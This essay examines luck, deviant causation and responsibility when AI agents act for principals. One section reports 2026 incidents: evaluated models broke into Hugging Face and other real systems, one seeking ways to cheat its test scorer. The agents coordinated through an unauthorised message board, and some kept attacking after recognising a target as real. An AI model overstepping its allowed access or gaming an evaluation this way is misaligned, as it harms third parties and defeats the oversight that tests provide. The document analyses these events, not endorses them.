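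The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, and they have no such chance when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the research leader had a chance earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. This reply is easier to accept when the odds were known. The careful manager knew that deletion was possible, so it is reasonable to expect her to explain how she reduced the risk and why she thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

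Luck still plays some part on this view, since only the manager whose agent deletes the records has a loss to explain. But that is a difference in the scope of responsibility, which Zimmerman accepts. The view doesn't excuse the developer either. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, so the manager and the developer can both be fully answerable for one deletion. They leave open who should pay.

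Matthias's argument is more persuasive when the odds weren't known. Suppose the developer updates the agent after the manager has finished her tests, and the update raises the risk of deletion from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. She had no reason to expect the change. The developer ran 300 tests and saw nothing wrong, but 300 are too few to reveal even the higher risk reliably. With 3,000 tests, it would have had about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion. If the extra tests were cheap, the developer is to blame for not running them. If they were impossible or prohibitively expensive, nobody may be to blame for the first deletion, but the developer is to blame for later ones if it learns of the first and leaves the update in place.

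## When the agent reaches the goal by a route nobody planned

In nine of the 1,000 imagined runs, the disk-space agent frees the space by moving files to another team's server without permission. The manager wanted the space, acted to get it, and got it as a result. It is still unclear whether she freed it intentionally, because an intention can cause the wanted result by the wrong kind of route, which philosophers call deviant causation.

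### Nerves and wild pigs

Donald Davidson gave the best-known example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Shepherd retells a milder case from Alfred Mele, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over.

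In both cases, the trouble comes between the state of mind and the movement, which is why philosophers call it basic deviance. In another of Davidson's cases, it comes later. A man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. He fired the shot intentionally, and things went wrong only afterwards. This is consequential deviance. (The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft code, has a rule for results that are too remote or accidental.)

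The first kind could happen to a principal. Someone who means harm might be so alarmed by the instruction he has just typed that his hand jerks and hits Enter. But launching an agent takes only a second, and people rarely do it by a nervous slip. The agent may then take a hundred steps while the principal is elsewhere, and any of them can depart from the plan. Delegation therefore mostly raises the second kind.

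### How much of the route was in the plan

For cases that go wrong after the act, Pears's *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions* looks for a mismatch between what happened and what the person intended. In his example, a gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise gives the enemy a fatal heart attack. The gunman meant to stop his enemy's heart with a bullet, so the death doesn't match his plan. Similarly, if the manager meant the agent to clear out old logs, the nine runs don't match her plan.

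But she may not have had a particular method in mind. In Pears's example, a customer who buys a box of matches from a vending machine has only a general intention that the mechanism work in whatever way produces the box. A maintenance man who opens the machine to trace a fault has a specific intention about each movement inside it. Many principals are like the customer, who isn't interested in those movements, couldn't list them and can't check them. If the manager's plan was to free the space in any way that left customer data alone, the nine runs match it as well as the 930 do.

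Pears adds that the customer needs some general knowledge of vending machines to have even the general intention. That suggests a limit on "whatever works", which presumably doesn't cover a short circuit that happens to throw out a box of matches. The manager's "whatever works" probably doesn't cover other people's servers either, even if she never thought about them. We could find out by asking whether she would have refused if the agent had proposed the move beforehand. If so, the route was outside her plan.

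Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, doubts that adding detail to plans can solve the problem. Suppose the killer planned to shoot his victim in the chest. The bullet hits her there, but a bullet-proof vest stops it, and she falls onto a knife and dies. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill her, but someone could then invent another accident. Eventually the plan would contain more than anyone has in mind when they act.

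Di Nucci also argues that a perfect match between the plan and what happens isn't enough. Ian shoots Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero took over halfway. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed her. Similarly, suppose the office agent is heading for the wrong folder when a colleague notices and redirects it to the old logs. The manager gets just what she planned, but largely because of the colleague.

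The regress is less of a problem for the manager than the superhero case is. To judge the nine runs, we only need to know whether her plan allowed this one route, so nobody has to write out the whole plan.

### Whether a different intention would have changed the result

Christopher Peacocke proposed a test that resembles Bishop's account of control but is stricter. It requires every difference in the intention to make a corresponding difference to the behaviour. The climber's shaking hands fail this test because they would shake in much the same way whatever the climber intended.

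Erasmus Mayr objects that the test is too demanding. In an example he takes from Scott Sehon, a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. If he had tried for 69 or 71, his arm might have moved at the same speed, but he still moved it intentionally.

Mayr thinks it doesn't help to ask only for a rough correspondence. In his example, one man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. Another man can't, but once, by a fluke, his intention to wiggle them makes them move. Both men's ears would have stayed still without the intention, and there is no finer detail for the movement to depend on. The test therefore treats the two men alike, though only the first acts intentionally. Shepherd replies that Mayr has looked at too few cases, because over many attempts the first man would succeed far more often than the second.

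By this test, the amount of space freed in the nine runs follows the manager's intention closely, since the agent would presumably have moved twice as many files if she had asked for twice as much space. The route doesn't, because the same instruction led the agent to old logs in 930 runs and to the other team's server in nine. That supports saying that she freed the space intentionally but didn't intentionally move the files. But a capable agent adjusts almost any route to its goal, even an outrageous one, so if we ask only whether the *goal* was sensitive to her intention, we will hardly ever find deviance.

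### Routes that usually work

Shepherd's reply to Mayr relies on repetition, and so does his own account. Simplified a little, it states that a plan causes someone's behaviour in the normal, non-deviant way if:

1. the behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is fairly normal for that person in comparable circumstances;
2. it came about by a route that, when taken, leads to that degree of match often enough in those circumstances;
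3. the plan is one of its causes.

We find the comparable circumstances by starting from the actual ones and varying the details. Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. If we hold only his anxiety fixed, a good performance looks like a fluke, and if we hold only his rest fixed, it looks normal. Shepherd would hold both fixed, because Tormund was both anxious and well rested at the time. The stampede fails the second condition. If the herd had been a field further away, or the victim had been faster, a shot that wide would have killed nobody.

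Shepherd is writing about a person's own behaviour. If we extend his account to what an agent does for a principal, the nine runs are, surprisingly, not deviant, provided the manager planned only to free the space. The second condition depends on how often a route works when taken, not on how often it is taken. If the agent tries the other team's server in ten runs out of 1,000 and gets the space in nine of them, the route is rare but works 90 percent of the time.

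If she planned to free the space *by deleting old logs*, the verdict changes. The nine runs then free the space, but not by the means she planned. That degree of match occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred, so it isn't normal and fails the first condition.

Shepherd discusses three kinds of success that might seem to count against his account. In one, a basketball player's shots bounce several times on the rim but go in much of the time. Shepherd accepts that an odd route is not deviant if it works reliably in the circumstances. His account implies the same about the other team's server when the plan is simple.

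In one example of easy success, an angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall. Its intentions produce only random movements, but any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that every such fall is non-deviant, because the angel planned only to fall. Similarly, if a manager wants an agent to free space on a disk full of junk, deleting almost anything will work, so hardly any deletion could be deviant unless her plan was more specific than freeing the space.

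The remaining case is a person who succeeds only 4 percent of the time. If the successes and failures come by different routes, Shepherd would examine each route separately. If they come by the same route, he counts the successes as lucky but not deviant. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, which requires the route to succeed "with sufficient frequency", unless 4 percent is sufficient. But he is surely right that luck and deviance are different things. The ill-wisher is extremely lucky when his agent deletes the customer records, but nothing about the route is strange. The manager was always likely to get her space, but in the nine runs she gets it by a strange route.

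The verdict also depends on how common the route is. Suppose an update makes the agent use the other team's server in 400 runs out of 1,000. Getting the space without deleting the logs would then be fairly normal, and the first condition might no longer exclude it, even if the manager's plan mentioned the logs. If so, an agent that ignores her plan more often would produce fewer deviant results, which is odd.

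Frequency matters for a more sensible reason. If the original agent runs every night for a year on ten servers, it will move files to the other team's server about 33 times. The first move might surprise the manager. But if the other team complains and she changes nothing, she can hardly keep saying that such moves aren't part of how she gets her space.

### Control instead of causes

Di Nucci would give up causal theories of action altogether. These theories hold that something is an intentional action because the right mental states caused it. He points out that the climber has lost control of the rope and that nobody controls the pigs. If acting intentionally requires control, the right mental causes aren't enough.

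Di Nucci prefers Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci presents this approach as promising but unfinished. Shepherd agrees that control is essential but thinks a causal theory can include it, as his own does.

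Guidance is difficult to apply to anything that people launch and then leave. No gunman can correct a bullet in flight, so by Frankfurt's standard Ian wouldn't guide the bullet even without the superhero. Similarly, the manager who types one sentence and goes home can't intervene in either the nine runs or the 930. If she had stayed to watch and could have stopped the agent, she would have guided both kinds of run. Guidance may explain why watching an agent matters, but by itself it doesn't distinguish the nine deviant runs from the 930.

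### When the intermediary chooses the means

The manager might say that the agent, not she, chose the other team's server. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later free and deliberate act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation. If a householder leaves a ladder outside and a burglar climbs it, we say the burglar caused the theft. If the agent's choice were like the burglar's, the move wouldn't be the manager's doing.

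Philosophers have a similar dispute about bodily movement. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce the matching movements. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) quotes John Bishop's explanation of why the patient isn't acting: even if the neurophysiologist always follows the patient's intentions, it remains "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the patient's body moves. Peacocke concluded that the route from an intention to an action must never run through another person's intentions.

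That rule excludes too much, as *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out. Suppose an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant also acts intentionally, but the patient still seems to move his own arm. Bishop tried to separate this case from the neurophysiologist's by asking whose brain receives feedback about the movement. *Agential Systems* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, just as the assistant passes on the signals.

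Whatever the answer, a principal isn't in the patient's position. The patient should have direct control of his own body and has lost it to someone else. The manager never expected direct control over each file, any more than someone who hires a builder expects to lay the bricks. Nor is the agent much like the burglar, who had nothing to do with the householder. It was carrying out her instruction when it moved the files. (Courts ask a related question about employees who stray from their instructions, namely whether they were still acting within the scope of their employment.)

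*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) gives another reason not to treat an AI agent's choice as a free human act. It argues that language models can't undertake commitments, however capable they become, because they have no place in the practices through which people challenge and sanction one another. On this view, people remain accountable for what the models produce, so the manager can't pass responsibility to the agent. But this doesn't make the route any less deviant, since a route that runs through wild pigs is deviant even though pigs can't undertake commitments either.

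### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident raised these questions in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and meant to keep them off the open internet. It said they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. In its technical report in August, OpenAI called their actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

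The test was supposed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness by itself. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure that ability, so if that was OpenAI's plan, the break-in didn't achieve it, even by a deviant route. In the nine runs, by contrast, the manager does get real disk space.

The answer changes if we describe the plan more loosely. OpenAI's July statement describes the test as prompting models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and the break-in fits that description well. This doesn't mean OpenAI intended the break-in, since the company plainly meant the attacks to stay inside the test. But we can say the models departed from the plan only if we count that limit as part of it.

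The result also depended on OpenAI's choices. In later experiments, when OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models normally have, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could therefore have made the break-in much less likely, although it didn't choose the break-in as a means to anything.

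The best figures on how often such routes occur come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents, but among 533 that were active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

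Difficult tasks seem to explain much of this. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent chosen at random was therefore unlikely to take part, but one with access to the board and a task that seemed impossible was very likely to.

Shepherd's method starts from the actual circumstances, which included the impossible tasks and the board. Joining the attack was normal in those circumstances, but his second condition still fails because the route didn't lead to what OpenAI wanted. It didn't serve the agents' narrower goal very well either. Wijk and colleagues think that goal was mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and they report that activity fell partly because the attack revealed little that would help to deceive the scorer.

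By Frankfurt's standard, OpenAI had less control than a coasting driver, but more than someone who has fired a gun. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. An alert on 27 June had already led staff to discover agents misusing internal systems during the same test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later found that attempts to get around limits had become more common during training, where they sometimes earned rewards. The incident is therefore rather unlike the stampede, because OpenAI's training had made this sort of route more likely, while the gunman had no reason to expect the pigs.

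OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models were meant to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions prescribed no method and wrongly stated that there was no internet access.

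In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company. Anthropic had planned roughly this kind of attack, but on a different target. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But in all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and this did not make it stop.

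In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also attacked a real target after an outside testing company, Irregular, mistakenly left it with internet access. Irregular had also been Anthropic's partner in the affected tests. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it too was supposed to capture a hidden piece of information. In a statement that Shepparton News published, Meta compared the incident to those at other companies.

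After three such disclosures in little more than two weeks, a company that runs a hacking test can no longer treat an attack on a real target as a freak event like the stampede. It can also make its plan more specific by stating the limits in the instructions. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the test.

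## What people judge when chance or an AI stands between wish and result

Philosophers who disagree about luck and control often appeal to intuitions about what sounds right to say, but their theories may influence those intuitions. Experiments on people with no theory to defend can at least show how common the intuitions are.

### Marksmen and gumballs

In an experiment that Joshua Knobe published in 2003, Jake needs a bull's-eye to win a rifle contest. In one version, he is an expert and shoots perfectly. In the other, he is a poor shot, his hand slips and the bullet goes wild, but it hits the bull's-eye anyway. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) reports that 79 percent of participants said the expert hit the bull's-eye intentionally, while only 28 percent said so of the poor shot.

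The two versions differ in several ways at once. The expert has more skill, better odds and probably more confidence, and nothing disturbs his shot. Ericson, Denison and colleagues (2023) removed skill from the story in *Probability and intentional action*. Across five experiments, 1,410 people judged stories in which a girl wants a certain kind of gumball and gets it from a machine that dispenses gumballs at random. People agreed more strongly that she got it intentionally when the odds were good than when they were poor, but even with good odds they agreed only mildly. Their agreement was stronger when she had chosen that machine over another with worse odds.

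Her beliefs also mattered, but people gave more credit to a girl who actually improved her chances than to one who only became convinced that she would succeed.

This is a problem for the view that a high success rate is enough to make an outcome intentional, at least as an account of how people ordinarily talk. The girl with one good machine has good odds but did nothing to get them, much like Mike with his dice. A manager who compares two agents and picks the more reliable one is like the girl who chose between machines. If her company instead gives her a single agent with one button, people may hesitate to say that she freed the disk space intentionally, even if the agent succeeds 93 percent of the time.

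### Lotteries, mirages and a stopped clock

Pavese and colleagues asked 157 people about Alvin, who wants to lose his employer's lottery. Each person read one version of the story and rated the statement that he lost intentionally, from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 2 when the draw was fair and 44 when it was rigged and Alvin knew.

A mean of 2 is almost exactly the midpoint, and the ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 34). So people were divided or unsure about whether Alvin's loss in the fair draw was intentional, although he was almost certain to lose. The rigged draw gave him both knowledge and control, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them made the difference.

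Two of their other stories vary what the person knows while the action stays the same. In one, a desert guide sees what looks like water to the north and leads her group there. The mean rating for bringing the group to water intentionally was 28 when she saw real water, and −11 when she saw a mirage and there happened to be a hidden pool in the same direction. In the other, a spy has to send a signal at exactly 4 pm and times it by a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. The mean was 14, compared with 44 when the clock worked.

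The spy's case looks like good evidence that knowledge matters, because she presses the button when she means to. But someone who favours control could reply that if she had looked at the clock five minutes later, she would have sent the signal at the wrong time.

Her case is also a problem for the theory that acting intentionally depends on knowing how. People agreed almost as strongly that she knew how to send the signal on time when the clock had stopped (40) as when it worked (44). Pavese and colleagues suspected that readers were thinking of what she could normally do, so they asked again about that particular Tuesday and that device. This time the rating for know-how fell from 46 to 31, but the rating for intentionality fell further, from 46 to 12. Luck therefore seems to affect judgments of intentionality partly through something other than know-how.

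### The wish as a cause

Quillien (2026) proposes in *Luck and intentional action* that people call a result intentional when the person's desire for it was a strong cause of it. On this theory, "Jake intentionally hit the bull's-eye" means roughly that Jake hit the bull's-eye because he wanted to.

People rank causes, and the theory depends on this. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but we say that the lightning caused it. Psychologists explain this by supposing that we imagine other ways events might have gone and judge causes by their necessity and robustness. A cause is necessary if the result wouldn't have happened without it, and robust if it would still have produced the result in slightly different circumstances. The novice's wish to hit the bull's-eye was necessary, because he wouldn't have fired without it. But it wasn't robust, because in most of the alternatives he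 has the same wish and misses.

The ill-wisher who launches the disk-space agent once is in the novice's position. He would not have launched it without his wish, but the same wish would have failed in 999 of 1,000 runs. If he plans to keep relaunching the agent until the records are gone, his wish is also a robust cause, and the theory implies that people should be more willing to say he deleted them intentionally.

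Robustness concerns the real odds, even when a person believes they are different. Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman told people about Earl, an excellent bowler who thinks the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary wooden ones, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said he did so intentionally.

Quillien tested the theory in three studies. In each, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the person got the result intentionally, whether it happened because the person wanted it, whether the person knew how to bring it about, and whether the action made the result more likely.

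The first study used Knobe's marksmen, along with versions in which Jake shoots his aunt for an inheritance. The 198 participants read all four stories. On average, they rated the expert's success at 6.65 for intentionality and the novice's at 5.19. They rated the wish as a cause similarly, at 6.56 and 5.35. Skill mattered less for both ratings when Jake killed his aunt, possibly because murder is wrong or because a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

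In a sharper test from another study, Liz wants a green gumball from a machine with two buttons. Button G normally draws at random from a container of mostly green gumballs, and button P from one of mostly purple gumballs. She presses G and gets a green gumball. In some versions she knows what the buttons do, and in others she picks a button at random. In some the machine works properly, and in others a mix-up makes G draw from the mostly purple container.

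If Liz picked the button at random, her wish for green did not lead her to G, so it shouldn't matter much how well G works. If she knew what the buttons did, it should matter a lot. Ratings from 142 people followed this pattern. The mean for intentionality was 4.88 when she knew and 2.91 when she didn't, and 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when there was a mix-up. The mix-up made more difference when she knew. The ratings for causation showed the same interaction, but those for know-how and probability did not. (Quillien had excluded another 56 people, more than a quarter of those recruited, for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the story.)

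The remaining study, on Kraemer's puzzle, had 673 participants. In all three studies, the causation rating best predicted the intentionality rating. Each weight below is the average rise in the intentionality rating, in standard deviations, when one of the other ratings rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same.

| Study | People | The wish caused it | Knew how | Raised the probability |
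|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marksmen | 198 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Kraemer's puzzle | 673 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gumball buttons | 142 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

An outcome can happen because someone wanted it without her having brought it about intentionally, though people's judgments of the two are closely related. Across the twelve conditions of the three studies, the average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.98, about what one would expect if one question paraphrased the other. Quillien and German imagine a king whose advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and build it without asking him. The bridge exists because he wanted it, but he didn't build it intentionally, since he never decided anything. Quillien and German tested a case in which their theory predicts a difference between the two judgments, and found one. An AI agent that guessed its principal's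 wishes and acted on them without an instruction would be in much the same position as the advisers.

The evidence is less conclusive about what produces the judgements. Quillien estimates that causal judgements account for 45 to 64 percent of the effects on intentionality, but accepts that the evidence is mostly correlational. He also argues that the mix-up counts against theories based on control, because it happens after Liz has pressed the button and can no longer intervene. That objection is fair if control means being able to intervene, but it doesn't work against Shepherd, who measures control by how often a plan succeeds. Pressing G succeeds less often when there is a mix-up, so Liz has less control by that measure.

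### Joan, Bill and path eight

Joan wants to kill Bill. She can pull a lever that fires a lethal arrow at random down one of ten paths, and she knows that Bill is at the end of path eight. She pulls it, the arrow goes down path eight, and Bill dies. People say that she killed Bill intentionally but not that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight. Yet the two results are equally likely, because Bill dies if and only if the arrow takes that path.

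This is a version of Kraemer's puzzle, named after E. R. Kraemer, who in 1978 sharpened Butler's problem about Brown and his die. Pavese and Henne (2023), in *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer’s Puzzle*, wrote the story about Joan. Quillien used it together with a harmless story in which Sally wins a car on a game show if a machine picks one of the few green balls from a container of mostly purple ones. Each participant read one story and answered questions about either the end or the means. The mean ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

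| | Joan killed Bill | Joan sent the arrow down path eight | Sally won the car | Sally got a green ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did it intentionally | 6.01 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| It happened because she wanted it | 5.39 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| She knows how to do it | 5.01 | 2.13 | 4.36 | 2.88 |
| Her action raised its probability | 6.31 | 4.74 | 4.82 | 4.15 |

The causal theory explains Joan's case neatly. Bill's death depends on her wish in a way that the arrow's path does not. If she hadn't wanted Bill to die, she would have left the lever alone, and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight.

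The explanation fails for Sally, though it should apply to her too, since nothing in the reasoning about Joan requires a murder. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, but saw no difference in causation. Quillien accepts that at least part of the puzzle may need another explanation.

Pavese and Henne's explanation is that Joan knows a way to kill Bill, by getting the arrow down path eight, but no reliable way to get it there. The explanation fits Sally's case better, because people did think she knew more about how to win the car than about how to get a green ball.

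In a study by Pavese and Henne, Jane wins a car if pressing a button opens the third of ten doors. When someone had fixed the button so that the third door was certain to open, and Jane knew this, people agreed strongly that she intentionally won the car (43 on a scale from −50 to 50) and intentionally opened the door (44). When she didn't know it was fixed, the ratings were −8 and −20. Her chance of success was 100 percent both times, so the success rate can't be all that people care about.

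These results are hard to reconcile with those about Earl, who also didn't know how good his odds were. Quillien suggests that people imagine the situation without the rigging because rigging is abnormal, whereas wooden pins are normal. A simpler explanation may be that Earl still knows how to bowl.

A larger follow-up with 598 people gave the know-how explanation less support. If that explanation were right, telling Jane about the fixed button should have shrunk the gap in intentionality between winning the car and opening the door, but Pavese and Henne found no reliable sign that it did. When they repeated the test with Joan and a fixed lever, the gap fell from 58 points to 25.

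Neither theory easily explains why people judge Joan and Sally so differently. In Quillien's study, people thought Joan knew how to kill Bill only a little better than Sally knew how to win the car, yet they rated the killing as far more intentional. This gives some support to Lowe's view that the wrongness of killing explains the difference, though the stories differ in other ways too. But wrongness can't be the whole explanation. Thomas Nadelhoffer asked people about Fred, who wins a lottery by guessing a ten-digit code, and about a man who stops a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a ten-digit password. Most people denied that Fred won intentionally but said that the other man intentionally prevented the explosion. Perhaps people are more willing to ignore luck when a great deal depends on the result.

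By analogy with Joan's case, many people would probably say that the ill-wisher deleted the customer records intentionally, although most philosophers think luck rules this out. They might hesitate only if asked whether he intentionally made the agent choose the particular command that deleted them.

### When an AI chooses the means

A lever doesn't choose a path, whereas an AI agent may seem to choose how to carry out an instruction. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and causes financial losses. In one version the user told it to make money by hacking. In another the user only told it to make money. In a third the AI decided by itself that it wanted more influence in society, and that money would help. People rated how far the user and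 the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100:

| Who chose what | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People seem to treat the AI's choice of means a little like the burglar's choice in Hart and Honoré's example, as something that comes between the user and the harm. That would reduce the blame on a manager whose agent moved files to another team's server without permission. But the bottom row is a reason not to read too much into the exact figures. A user who never asked for money still received 49 points of blame, so some ratings may reflect people's uncertainty about what to say.

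Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person's blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. When an AI explicitly ordered the hacking, the person who carried it out was still blamed more (87) than the AI (57). Obeying an instruction therefore excuses an AI more than it excuses a human, presumably because people think a human could have refused.

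In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, who had either ignored the results of a security test or never carried one out. People saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer hardly changed their view of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user. The drop was clearest when the user had asked only for money, even though in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised.

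Changing how the story described the AI had a similar effect. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, participants gave the user who had asked only for money lower ratings for causation (25, down from 51) and blame (28, down from 50). The user had done the same thing in both versions, and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed total. A company might therefore make its customers or itself look less responsible just by describing its product as several components.

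### Asking for profit without asking for lies

If people blame a user less when the AI chooses the means, a user who wants something improper has a reason to leave the means vague. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

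In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program. Those who delegated either wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll, chose example data to train the program, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose training data and 15 percent of those who set the dial. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

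The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. But this can't explain the fall from 95 to 75 percent with explicit rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

They think that vague goals make cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine to lie. But people may still intend the lies. The rolls had already happened, so the only way to make more money was to misreport them. Anyone who understood the task and turned the dial towards profit was aiming at false reports as a means, whether or not they thought of it that way. The manager who asks for disk space is different, because her agent can easily free it without touching anyone else's server.

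Chance also played a small part. The ten rolls added up to 35, and the dial setting fixed a target between 35 and 60. The program then altered randomly chosen rolls until the total reached the target. At full profit every report had to be a six, which left nothing to chance. At intermediate settings, the participant had chosen roughly how much to cheat but not which rolls to falsify. That resembles what Bentham called an indiscriminate intention. Köbis and colleagues didn't investigate whether this randomness affected how people behaved.

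People do not always seem to cheat more through machines than through other people. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the same dice game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to machines and to humans. In a similar game about tax, they asked machines to declare 83 percent of their income on average, and humans 85 percent.

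Human assistants and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. The humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models, all now old, carried out about 95 percent in the dice game and 60 percent in the tax game. According to Quillien's theory, a dishonest wish should therefore be a stronger cause of the result when the intermediary is a machine, because a machine is less likely to refuse. People should then be more willing to call the result intentional.

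### What these judgements can settle

Quillien and German say they are defining the ordinary concept of intentional action, not intentional action itself. Even that may be too ambitious, since Machery (2008) argues in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that we can't tell what such findings show about the concept without an agreed theory of what it takes to use it competently. For example, if people call a killing more intentional because it is wrong, wrongness might be part of what the word means to them, or it might be distorting their judgement.

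But philosophers can't simply ignore ordinary usage. The review *The Knobe Effect* quotes Mele's warning against an analysis "wholly unconstrained" by the ordinary concept. Pavese and colleagues more modestly say that their own surveys show whether other people share their reactions to a case, which helps to rule out a bias towards a favourite theory.

The surveys seem to count against the claims that good odds are *obviously* enough to make a result intentional and that a lucky killing is *obviously* unintentional. They can't refute Shepherd, who accepts that his verdict on Mike is unintuitive but thinks there are good reasons for it.

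None of these studies asked people to judge the principal of an AI agent whose randomness was explicit. The gumball machine and Joan's lever are openly random, but they aren't agents. Carro and Lagnado's AI is an agent, but their study varied how much it decided, not how likely it was to hack. The program in Köbis and colleagues' dice game acted partly at random, but participants weren't asked what its users had done intentionally.

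A direct test would show people the odds for the disk-space agent and vary what the principal wants, knows and can choose. One version could distinguish several of the theories. In it, the agent deletes customer records in 999 runs out of 1,000, and an ill-wisher who believes the chance is only 1 in 1,000 launches it once. He deletes the records intentionally if a high success rate is enough, but not if he has to know a reliable way of doing it. Under Quillien's theory, the answer depends on whether people see such an agent as normal, like Earl's wooden pins, or as rigged, like Jane's button.

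## Intent in criminal and contract law when an agent acts

Criminal codes define the states of mind that offences require mostly by what a person wanted or expected, and hardly at all by skill or control. A court trying the ill-wisher would therefore not have to decide whether luck rules out intentional action.

### The ladder of blame

The best-known definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) calls its provisions on states of mind its most significant influence on American criminal law. These provisions define four ranked levels of culpability. The last column applies them to the loss of customer records in the disk-space example, with some new variations.

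| State of mind | What it requires | Whom it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | The ill-wisher, and the manager who tells the agent to delete customer records to make room |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A manager who wants only space but knows that her version of the agent deletes customer records on nearly every run |
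| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager who knows that the agent can open the customer folder and doesn't bother to block it |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | A manager who never considers what the agent can open |

A person who acts with a more culpable state of mind also meets the requirements for less culpable ones. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, so a prosecutor often doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the harm.

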